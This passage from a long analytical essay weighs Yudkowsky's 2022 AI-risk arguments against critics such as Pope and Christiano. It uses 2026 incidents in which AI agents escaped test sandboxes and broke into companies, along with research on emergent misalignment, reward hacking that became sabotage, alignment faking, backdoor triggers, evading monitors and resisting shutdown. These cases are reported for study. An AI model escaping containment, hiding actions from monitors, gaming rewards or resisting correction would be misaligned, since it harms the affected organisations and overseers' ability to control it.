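Four years later, there were some early failures to look at. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had been testing their cybersecurity skills in an environment it thought was isolated. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research prototype, and OpenAI noticed something wrong only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion,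 according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Other developers soon reported similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. These dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

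None of this shows an AI trying to seize power. OpenAI attributed the July intrusion to models trying to solve the tests it had set them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In some of the other cases, testers had mistakenly left a route to the internet open and had told the models they were in a simulation, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. A model that attacks a real company under those conditions is partly acting on a false description of its surroundings. The July agents are more worrying because they got round OpenAI's controls for containing them.

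OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued.

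In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

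On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. On 3 December, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred other employees, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

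### Did the early warnings work?

Much of this fits Christiano's picture. Systems at several companies failed visibly, everyone survived, and the developers changed what they were doing. Hugging Face, a defender outside the responsible company, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Unlike the managers in Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, the managers in 2026 stopped for a while. They had stronger evidence than a speculative warning, but Anthropic's managers acted without a new accident.

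The incidents also illustrate Yudkowsky's worry that problems will appear only as systems become more capable. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that earlier models stopped when they met the limits of their test environment, whereas a newer one kept trying and sometimes got past them. Developers who had watched only the earlier models would have seen little of this behaviour. OpenAI concluded that tests never fully match real use, so it should release models in a limited way, watch them closely and step in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to learn from recoverable failures, but it doesn't protect against the first unrecoverable one.

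Fixes had mixed results too. OpenAI hardened its systems after July, but a model still reached the internet in September. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. Hindustan Times reported that the company suspected but was not sure that a safety measure, training the models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, had contributed.

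Most of the repairs were to containment, the barriers around a model. Better barriers don't show that a model's goals have come to match its builders' goals, so they are little evidence that alignment will carry over to a much more capable system. A fix to a model's behaviour that still held in the next, stronger generation without further work would be better evidence, but the break-ins don't provide an example of one.

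They don't settle whether progress will be gradual either. World output was not growing anywhere near 19% a year in 2026, so on Christiano's account the period of very powerful AI had yet to begin. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* describes METR research that suggests this period could be short. According to that research, Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help. If a two-year gap shrinks to one year, developers have half as long to learn from the failures that happen during it, even if progress never jumps.

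Amodei also warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, IBTimes UK reported. Such a disaster would be terrible, but people would survive it and be warned, and Christiano's view allows for several such warnings before the critical try.

His hope that many defenders would provide safety looks less well founded, because it depends on the defenders having AI systems they can trust. In 2026, models from four leading developers broke into other people's computers. If the developers' systems share the same faults, adding more developers doesn't add much protection.

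### How much delay did competition allow?

The evidence on competition mostly supports Yudkowsky, who had allowed two years for five rivals to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The comparison is only indirect, because these companies had not built anything able to destroy the world, but the gaps suggest that rivals could catch up in less than two years.

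Short leads also make a pivotal act harder. Yudkowsky wanted the leader to act while few others had an AGI, and a lead of a few months leaves very little time to build, check and use one. A developer who accepts his argument would need either a much longer lead or an agreement that slows everyone down.

If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. A method that took five extra years would delay it more than forty times as long. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

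Amodei wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", Ortutay reported, partly because he believed people can build AI safely. President Donald Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

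Anthropic adopted one small limit on its own pace. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

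## Why did they expect trained-in good behaviour to fail in a much smarter system?

Developers can't teach an AI not to kill people by letting it kill some and penalizing it. However much time competition allows, they must train it where its mistakes are survivable, then rely on what it learned there once it is powerful enough to be dangerous. In items 10 to 22 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that the AI's abilities will carry over to the dangerous setting much better than its good behaviour will.

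### From safe training to dangerous use

A distributional shift is a difference between the situations in an AI's training and the ones it later meets. If the shift is small, there is a limit to how much more often the AI can misbehave. If it misbehaves in at most a fraction ε of training situations, and no situation comes up more than k times as often in use as in training, then it misbehaves in at most kε of the situations in use. With ε at one in a million and k at 1,000, that is at most one in a thousand. But if a situation never came up in training, no finite k covers it, and the limit no longer applies.

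Yudkowsky thinks the situations that matter most are of this kind. While people are still correcting a misaligned AI, it must be too weak to do them serious harm. He thinks the safe level of capability is low, because an AI much smarter than its operators might evade their control just by producing text for them to read.

Another obstacle is that an AI can't practise a pivotal act. Nobody could afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and people would notice a failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs. The AI therefore has to succeed at something it has never tried, so both its abilities and its alignment must extend far beyond its training.

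Becoming more intelligent is itself a shift, even if nothing outside the AI changes. A smarter AI notices options that a weaker one would miss. A model that can't write working malware has never passed up a real chance to use it, so its clean record is weak evidence of what a more able model would do.

The lack of a guarantee is not in itself a reason to expect failure. People often behave decently in situations nobody prepared them for, and neural networks often do well on inputs unlike their training data. Yudkowsky needs a reason why good behaviour in particular would break down, and most of the remaining items are his attempts to give one.

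### Problems that arrive late

In item 13, Yudkowsky considers the order in which alignment problems will appear as AI becomes more capable. One of them is deception, where an AI changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He guesses that deception will appear about halfway through, so about half of the problems would arise after AI systems had begun to hide their misalignment.

The figure of one half comes entirely from the assumption that deception falls at the median. If deception were the third of the twenty problems, 17 would follow it, and if it were the eighteenth, only two would. Yudkowsky offers the median as a guess for somebody who knows nothing else about the order. Such a person could also treat all twenty positions as equally likely. On average, 9.5 problems would then follow deception, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure, but there would be a 15% chance that no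 more than two did, including a 5% chance that none did. Somebody who knows nothing about the order therefore has good reason to expect some problems after deception, but little reason to expect any particular number.

People know a little about the order in which problems will appear. Deception probably won't come first, because to deceive its trainers, an AI has to represent the fact that it is in training and that its behaviour will affect the result. Developers could also study an early, clumsy attempt at deception while it was still easy to spot. Yudkowsky's argument depends on how many problems first appear after AI systems become good at deceiving people, which may be long after they first try.

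Developers could also provoke late problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they foresaw every problem, reproduced each one in the right form and found solutions that still worked on the real system. Suppose there are ten late problems, and developers have an independent 90% chance of success at each of these three steps for each problem. Their chance of handling all ten is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the chance at each step is 99%, it rises to about 74%. But these figures assume that every problem is fatal and needs its own solution. If the problems shared a cause and one method dealt with all ten, three steps at 90% each would give developers a 73% chance.

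The hardest situation to rehearse is one in which the AI really could overpower its operators. Developers could stage fake opportunities to do so and train the AI not to take them, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce an incoherent set of patches that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence, whose thoughts would be very different. The situation would be new to the operators too, because all their experience would come from systems that could not overpower them.

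### What does training put inside the system?

Training scores a network's outputs, and many different goals can produce the same outputs on the training examples. If developers reward an AI for helping its users, the finished system might pursue the users' welfare, their approval, or the reward itself. As long as all three goals produce the same outputs in training, the loss is the same and gradient descent doesn't favour one over another. The goals lead to different behaviour when the AI finds a way to win approval by misleading someone.

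Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. Yudkowsky claims that even an exactly correct objective won't produce inner alignment by default. Developers also have no general method for putting a chosen goal inside a network or checking that it is there, because the loss depends only on behaviour they can observe.

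Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher and one of Yudkowsky's main critics, agrees with part of this. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) argues that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. It compares language models to water, which moves to wherever its gravitational energy is lowest but never digs out a lakebed to get lower still. In the same way, a model can predict text extremely well without trying to make the world's text easier to predict. Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, takes this as a reason to doubt that an AI trained to predict people will develop a strange goal based on prediction. So a model's failure to adopt its training objective isn't enough to show that it will adopt a dangerous one.

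Yudkowsky thinks the result would be fatal even if training installed its objective exactly, because developers can only reward outcomes that people rate highly, and people make systematic mistakes. Suppose raters approve of an honest "I don't know" 60% of the time and of a confident, made-up answer they can't check 70% of the time. An AI that maximises approval will make up an answer every time. Collecting more ratings would average out random errors, but here it would only teach the AI more accurately which made-up answers people believe.

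A powerful AI could also get high ratings by deceiving, threatening or replacing the raters. Sensors pose the same problem. In *Summary of “AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities”*, a cleaning robot whose task is to see no mess can succeed by closing its eyes. Yudkowsky's own example is that nobody knows how to specify a webcam picture that can appear only if the people outside the camera's view are safe. He thinks current methods can at best align an AI with known functions of its inputs and rewards, and that it would acquire a goal about the real world only by accident.

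This part of the argument depends on the AI pursuing its reward very hard and having the power to seize control of that reward. A weaker system with the same fault might flatter its users or cheat on a programming test, but developers could see this and try to correct it.

### Why would abilities carry over better than goals?

Yudkowsky's central conclusion, in item 21, is that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His reason is that experience corrects an AI's wrong beliefs but not its wrong goals. If an AI wrongly believes a bridge will hold, the bridge falls. If its way of forming beliefs is faulty, it keeps making bad predictions, which training penalises. There is roughly one set of right answers about how the world works, so many different tasks push an AI towards the same general skills. But pursuing people's approval instead of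 their welfare doesn't make an AI's predictions worse. It could know exactly what its builders wanted and build a bridge that stands while still pursuing something else.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that training keeps pushing AI systems towards good reasoning, because nearly every task rewards it. But he said that an AI can reason well whatever its goals are, and that nothing comparable pushes those goals towards what people want. He expected some AI eventually to become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He called this the "sharp left turn", and predicted that the AI's alignment would fail at the same time.

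He illustrated it with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its developers train AI systems in video games and simulations to follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft. The systems also answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment was easy, and then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training to accept being switched off stops working, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, while its training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal.

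Soares had in mind something like the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans hugely outperform chimpanzees without understanding or redesigning their own brains, and he was not predicting that the AI would necessarily rewrite its own code. He thought alignment was a normal scientific problem, not an extraordinarily difficult one in purely technical terms, but that it was harder because people would have to master it before they had much experience with general intelligence. His main complaint was that almost nobody was working on the hard parts. In a follow-up post, he went through current research proposals to show how they missed the problem of trained-in good behaviour failing in a much smarter system.

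If an AI's goals are a free parameter, nothing pulls them towards what people want, but nothing necessarily pushes them away either, which also helps Soares's critics. If training had given an AI a real concern for people's welfare, learning more physics would give it no obvious reason to drop that concern, and an AI that expects to serve its goals better by keeping them has a reason to protect them. Soares's argument is stronger for restrictions such as accepting shutdown or leaving resources alone, which obstruct whatever else the AI is trying to do. To show that the AI would lack the concern in the first place, he needs the earlier claim that training produces shallow substitutes for what developers intend.

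The researcher Beren Millidge has defended the opposite slogan, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse: An opinionated review*, Steven Byrnes (2025) sums up the case by saying that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but knows he is against making one. People can easily have preferences about things nobody can yet do, so an AI that has learned those preferences could apply them to abilities it gains later.

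Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to understand what people want, but they doubt that this understanding will govern what it does. The plague example assumes that it will, so it is a good reply only to people who think an AI won't understand.

### What human evolution is supposed to show

Much of the case rests on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes. It selected human ancestors by this one standard for their entire history, yet people use contraception. Our ancestors could not have reasoned about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Once people could reason about genes, they kept the old desires and didn't adopt fitness as a goal.

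Yudkowsky also fears that a fast gain in AI capability would cause many alignment failures at about the same time, leaving developers no chance to deal with them one by one. He bases this on the timing of the change in humans. Human behaviour still served fitness when people took up farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Many of the links between human desires and fitness broke together later, when contraception and a great deal of other technology arrived in a very short burst by evolutionary standards.

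He regards this as the only observed case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence, and complains that readers prefer evidence from processes that never produced any. But we can't tell from a single case how often such a process goes wrong, and people disagree about whether this one did. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose arguments Byrnes summarises, point out that humans are not extinct, that most people still want children, and that our descendants might spread through the galaxy. Byrnes replies that if people really wanted to maximise their fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides reach opposite conclusions because they judge success by different standards.

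In his preamble, Yudkowsky counts alignment as a success if anyone survives. By that standard, it is hard to say whether the analogy predicts success or failure. Humans did not adopt their "training objective", yet so far they still produce plenty of copies of human genes. An AI that failed in the same way might keep some people around. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that human technology is still at an early stage, and that an AI able to replace us with something it preferred would have no reason not to.

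### Pope's objections

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history has a specific explanation that doesn't apply to AI. Most animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes but pass on only changes to the genome. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, each generation could start from what the previous one had learned.

He estimates that a brain making two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, human brains had been learning quickly all along, and progress sped up because culture began to preserve some of what they learned, not because brains suddenly became far better at learning.

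AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small models that they delete after use. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with several times as much computing power as the last one, so even perfect reuse of the old computation would add relatively little.

Pope makes a separate objection to the comparison of goals. The genome corresponds to the code that sets up an AI's training, and the brain's connections correspond to the AI's weights. Evolution acts mainly on the genome, and each brain then learns from its surroundings. Somebody born today and somebody born 100,000 years ago therefore resemble two models trained separately on different data, rather than one model that behaved well in training and then changed once in use. Two separately trained models will usually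 differ more than one model does in two settings, so Pope thinks the analogy makes AI look less predictable than it is.

He illustrates the practical difference with ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against wanting it. AI developers can notice an unwanted preference and train against it. They can also give an AI examples of what they want, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to act on.

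For direct evidence, Pope paired each of eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, with each of eleven recent advances in AI capability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its training data. He expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. A new architecture might require some adjustment, but he thought ordinary engineering would handle it. He made an exception for research into networks' internal structure, which may have to start again when that structure changes. He recommended testing random pairs to check his prediction.

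### How good are the replies?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), objected to the "no" in Pope's title. He argued that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everybody would count that as good news about AI, so our actual history must be at least slightly bad news. This is correct, but the update could be very small. If our history is 1.1 times as likely in a world where AI goals generalise badly as in one where they generalise well, somebody who thought bad generalisation was 50% likely should raise that only to about 52%.

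Mowshowitz's stronger reply is that the pairs of techniques show alignment methods still work after changes among systems of similar ability, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict failure at a much higher level. He accepts that the pairs are some evidence, because the techniques could have conflicted at current levels, which would have been bad news. He also argues that if goals depend as heavily on the details of each training run as Pope's comparison of separate runs suggests, developers who keep training new systems with new data and methods have little reason to expect the same goals each time.

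Pope and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Pope accepted that progress might be very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, but he expected a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans, with more opportunity for experiments along the way. Mowshowitz thought many fast copies of a human-level researcher could take AI to vast superintelligence within a few years. METR's research suggested in 2026 that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which is a serious change for anyone trying to keep up but far less than a factor of 100,000.

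One commenter on Pope's essay argued that the arrival of culture can't explain the whole of humanity's rise. Farming societies became far more capable than other human groups long after culture had begun.

Byrnes makes a similar point, although he agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines a designer called Ev, who builds the human brain 100,000 years ago and gives it sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and a dislike of injury. She tests her humans in Africa, where they behave as she hoped. When she returns today, she finds video games, weight-loss drugs and birth control. Nobody has redesigned the brain since her tests, but people have produced new ideas, kept the ones that held up and built on them, creating a world her tests didn't cover.

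An AI that could do this by itself would repeatedly change its own situation without further training by its developers. In early 2025, Byrnes thought released models could not yet do this to any significant degree, so he regarded their good behaviour as untested against the shift he had in mind. He expected that shift to be more gradual than a single training run, possibly taking a couple of years.

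Ev did nothing for 100,000 years, whereas people can watch their AI systems and step in. Byrnes considers this a serious reason for optimism. But he worries that people will eventually stop supervising each step, because an AI that needs a human to judge every idea can't replace human researchers or speed them up tenfold. If he is right, developers will have to give up this protection to get the benefits they most want from AI.

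In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano had suggested comparing training to animal breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders choose the traits they want and keep checking for them. He thought that if careful people had bred humans for friendliness, it would plausibly last until abilities far beyond those of humans today. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* later used the same comparison to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which still relied on natural selection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also criticised the book's evolutionary analogy and complained that its arguments were not rooted in evidence.

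Breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers choose what to reward and can change their minds. But a version of the original problem remains, because a breeder selects dogs that seem friendly while the breeder is there. The breeder is also much cleverer than the dogs, an advantage developers wouldn't have over a much smarter system. Pope has shown that the comparison with evolution doesn't justify Yudkowsky's confidence in it. The arguments about deceived raters and untested situations don't depend on evolution, though, and Pope's main answer to them is that developers will recognise bad behaviour and stop rewarding it.

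### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models offer more direct evidence than these analogies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already had safety training, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

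On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans or giving harmful advice. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions, and training on secure code didn't produce them. In the most informative comparison, the training data contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class, and the model stayed well behaved. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change, and it also mattered whether supplying the code betrayed the user.

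The team also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. Testers who didn't know the phrase would have had little chance of finding the problem. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the team reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases, with a higher rate in the newer GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison gives no sign that more capable models resist the effect.

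These results support Yudkowsky's claim that developers don't directly control what training puts inside a system. Researchers trained the models to write bad code, and the models' behaviour changed much more broadly. But the models expressed their hostility openly, in reply to simple questions, and did not pursue any lasting plan. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that hid its goals would keep them.

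It also gives optimists some support, because if a few thousand bad examples can shift a model's behaviour across many subjects, good examples might do the same. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in such a model. That is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment consists of many unrelated behaviours that must each be fixed separately. However, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model and could see when it was better.

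### Cheating that turned into sabotage

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately, and Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether ordinary training that goes wrong could produce something similar. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. For example, a model that has to make a program pass a set of tests might make the test software exit early and report success.

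Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those methods would work on them. The model learned to cheat. At about the time its cheating rose sharply, it also scored worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody had trained it to show.

In one test, the researchers asked the model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning in which it planned to look aligned while pursuing something else. This is close to the deception in Yudkowsky's item 13, and it appeared in a model whose reasoning people could still read.

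After standard safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted by itself. Developers who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had succeeded. This is a small, real example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new setting, though neither setting involved a system much smarter than its testers.

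Three measures did help: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in its safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last method, called inoculation prompting, reduced the misaligned behaviour by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated almost every time it could. Apparently, a model that learns to cheat with permission mostly doesn't pick up the general tendency to misbehave that comes from learning to cheat against instructions. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train its Claude models.

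Developers can sometimes correct an unwanted side effect of training. In this case they found the side effect, formed an idea of its cause and removed most of it by changing one line of text. But they had to discover the cheating first. Yudkowsky worries about outputs whose faults people can't recognise, and giving a model permission to cheat would not help anyone notice those faults.

### When good behaviour did carry over

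Some of the best evidence against this expectation comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly breaking a rule. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles against such behaviour before acting.

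The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The effect of the training carried over well to situations outside its own examples. This result would be very surprising if trained good behaviour were always tied closely to the training situations.

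But the trained models also remarked more often, in their private reasoning, that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested than when they didn't. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising tests, though the researchers could not say exactly how much. A few serious failures also remained.

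A thirtyfold reduction is very valuable in a product that people can monitor and correct, even if part of it disappears in real use. The remaining doubt matters much more for a superintelligence on the first critical try. If a system behaves well because it recognises a test, its behaviour is no evidence of what it would do when it correctly judged that the situation was real and that it could win. More capable models will probably be better at telling tests from real situations, which would make such experiments harder to interpret.

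## Why did they think corrigibility, interpretability and checking would not be enough?

If good behaviour might not survive a large gain in ability, developers need a protection that doesn't depend on training the right goals into an AI. They could build an AI that lets people correct it, look inside it for signs of bad intentions, or check its work before using it. Yudkowsky rejects all three in items 23 to 35 of his list. In July 2022 Soares went through about a dozen research plans, most of them linked to a named researcher, and several of those researchers replied.

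### Why would an AI resist being switched off?

Yudkowsky separates two goals that AI builders might have. One is an AI that wants what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI would need no off switch, but he thinks nobody could build it on the first try because human values are too complicated. The other is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down even though it doesn't share all their values. He considers this less hopeless, though still fatal, and warns that people who confuse the two goals can miss that each has its own obstacle.

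Soares also thought that working out how to aim an AGI at anything was harder than deciding where to aim it. Corrigibility makes that decision easier, since the AI needs no detailed grasp of ethics, but developers would still have to work out how to aim the AI at corrigibility.

Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was hard to achieve because an AI can't accomplish its goal if it is switched off. As he put it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an AI's only goal is to bring coffee, which it values at 1. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off on the way, and the effort of disabling the switch would subtract 0.01. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected value of 0.99, so the AI disables it.

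The builders could offer the AI a reward, r, for being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.1r to the AI. If r is below 0.9, the AI still disables the switch. Pressing the switch also costs the AI 0.01, so if r is above about 1.01, it does best by pressing the switch immediately to collect the reward. The builders get the behaviour they want only if r lies between these values. If the AI then finds a task worth 5, r has to lie between 4.9 and about 5.01.

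Designers could make the reward adjust itself so that the AI always expects exactly as much reward from being switched off as from continuing to run. The AI would then have no reason to interfere with the switch, but it would also have no reason to maintain it. If maintenance took any effort, the AI would let the switch break. If the AI built a more capable assistant, it would not bother to give the assistant a switch.

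Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. This was one small organisation's attempt, and it concerned ideal agents that always maximise a fixed goal. A trained network might reliably defer to people without following any such formula. Yudkowsky answers that a network becomes more like an ideal agent as it gets better at pursuing goals, and that many lines of reasoning that lead away from corrigibility may appear only at high intelligence.

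He compares training an AI to be corrigible to teaching it a false sum. If developers trained a system on arithmetic until it learned the general method of addition, and then tried to teach it that 222 + 222 = 555, it might learn to give that answer on problems like the ones in its training. On very different problems, it would probably still use the general method. In the same way, he thinks, an AI that has learned how to get things done has learned that staying switched on helps, and developers would be asking it to believe the opposite in one special case.

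The comparison exaggerates in one respect. Someone who accepts that 222 + 222 = 555 can derive that 444 equals 555, which contradicts the rest of arithmetic. But an AI can prefer to obey its operators without contradicting anything it knows about the world. It can understand that disabling the switch would let it fetch more coffee and still not want to disable it. The conflict is between two of its goals, so the comparison fits an AI that wants something else and defers to its operators as an added exception.

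The evidence from 2026 is limited. OpenAI's newer model kept trying to get past the restrictions of its test environment. This is roughly what Yudkowsky's reasoning predicts, because the model treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. But nobody was trying to switch it off, and it may have learned to persist simply because training rewarded finished tasks.

### An AI with no other goal

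Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has proposed removing the conflict by giving the AI only one ultimate goal, which is to keep a particular person or group, called its principal, able to control and correct it. He calls this "corrigibility as singular target", or CAST, in a 2024 series of posts that begins with *0. CAST*. Such an AI would fetch coffee only because its principal had asked for it, so it would have no reason to continue if the principal asked it to stop.

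Harms thinks corrigibility is a fairly simple idea that underlies several kinds of good behaviour, including obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be modified. If he is right, an AI should be able to learn it more easily than the whole of human values, even with existing training methods, at least for familiar situations. He advises against training corrigibility alongside other desirable properties, although developers would naturally do so. An AI that also cares about, say, preventing suffering has a reason to resist its principal whenever corrigibility conflicts with that goal.

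The proposal also tolerates some error. An AI that is nearly corrigible should want to help people find and repair its remaining faults, and each repair should make it more willing to accept the next. Researchers call this a basin of attraction, because an AI that starts close enough to full corrigibility moves towards it. An AI with slightly wrong values of its own would instead defend them.

The main uncertainty is whether the basin is wide enough. If training gives an AI a slightly wrong idea of what it means for its principal to be in control, the AI might resist attempts to change that idea because it expects the change to make its principal lose control. One reader raised an example of this kind, and Harms himself has written about flaws in the proposal. Another reader, who thought highly of the series, considered the basin a real advantage but a weaker and less reliable one than the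 image suggests.

Harms also thinks a corrigible AI could be dangerous even if it worked as intended, because it does what its principal wants and the principal may be malicious or foolish. He thinks the most prudent course would be to halt work on more capable AI until the science catches up, and he intends his plan for the case where people build AGI anyway.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms largely agreed with MIRI that building superintelligence would lead to disaster by default. He also said that essentially no experimental work had followed his proposal, with no benchmark built for it, no model trained on it and no paper published testing it in practice. The proposal answers part of Yudkowsky's argument in theory, since the coffee calculation no longer applies to an AI that doesn't care about coffee. But it doesn't show that training can produce an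 AI whose only goal is corrigibility, and the inner alignment problem applies to that goal as much as to any other.

As a useful and fairly inexpensive first experiment, developers could train one model only to defer to its principal and another to defer and also be helpful, harmless and honest, then compare how they behave when a correction conflicts with a task. If the second model resisted correction more often, that would support Harms's warning, but the experiment would provide little evidence about a model much smarter than its testers.

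### What would reading a network achieve?

On interpretability, Yudkowsky says that people can't read what is going on inside a large network, that reading it wouldn't tell them how to build a safe one, and that training an AI against whatever they read would teach it to hide what they are looking for. Progress on one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

He made the claim about interpretability in 2022, with GPT-3 in mind. Researchers could graph which words a network attended to, but the graphs didn't show whether it was planning to kill anyone, which was what he wanted to know. He expected an AI's concepts to be so alien that people couldn't translate them into human thought even if they could see them. He also thought that observing an AI's behaviour wouldn't be enough, because an AI that understood its situation could choose what to show, including how intelligent it appeared.

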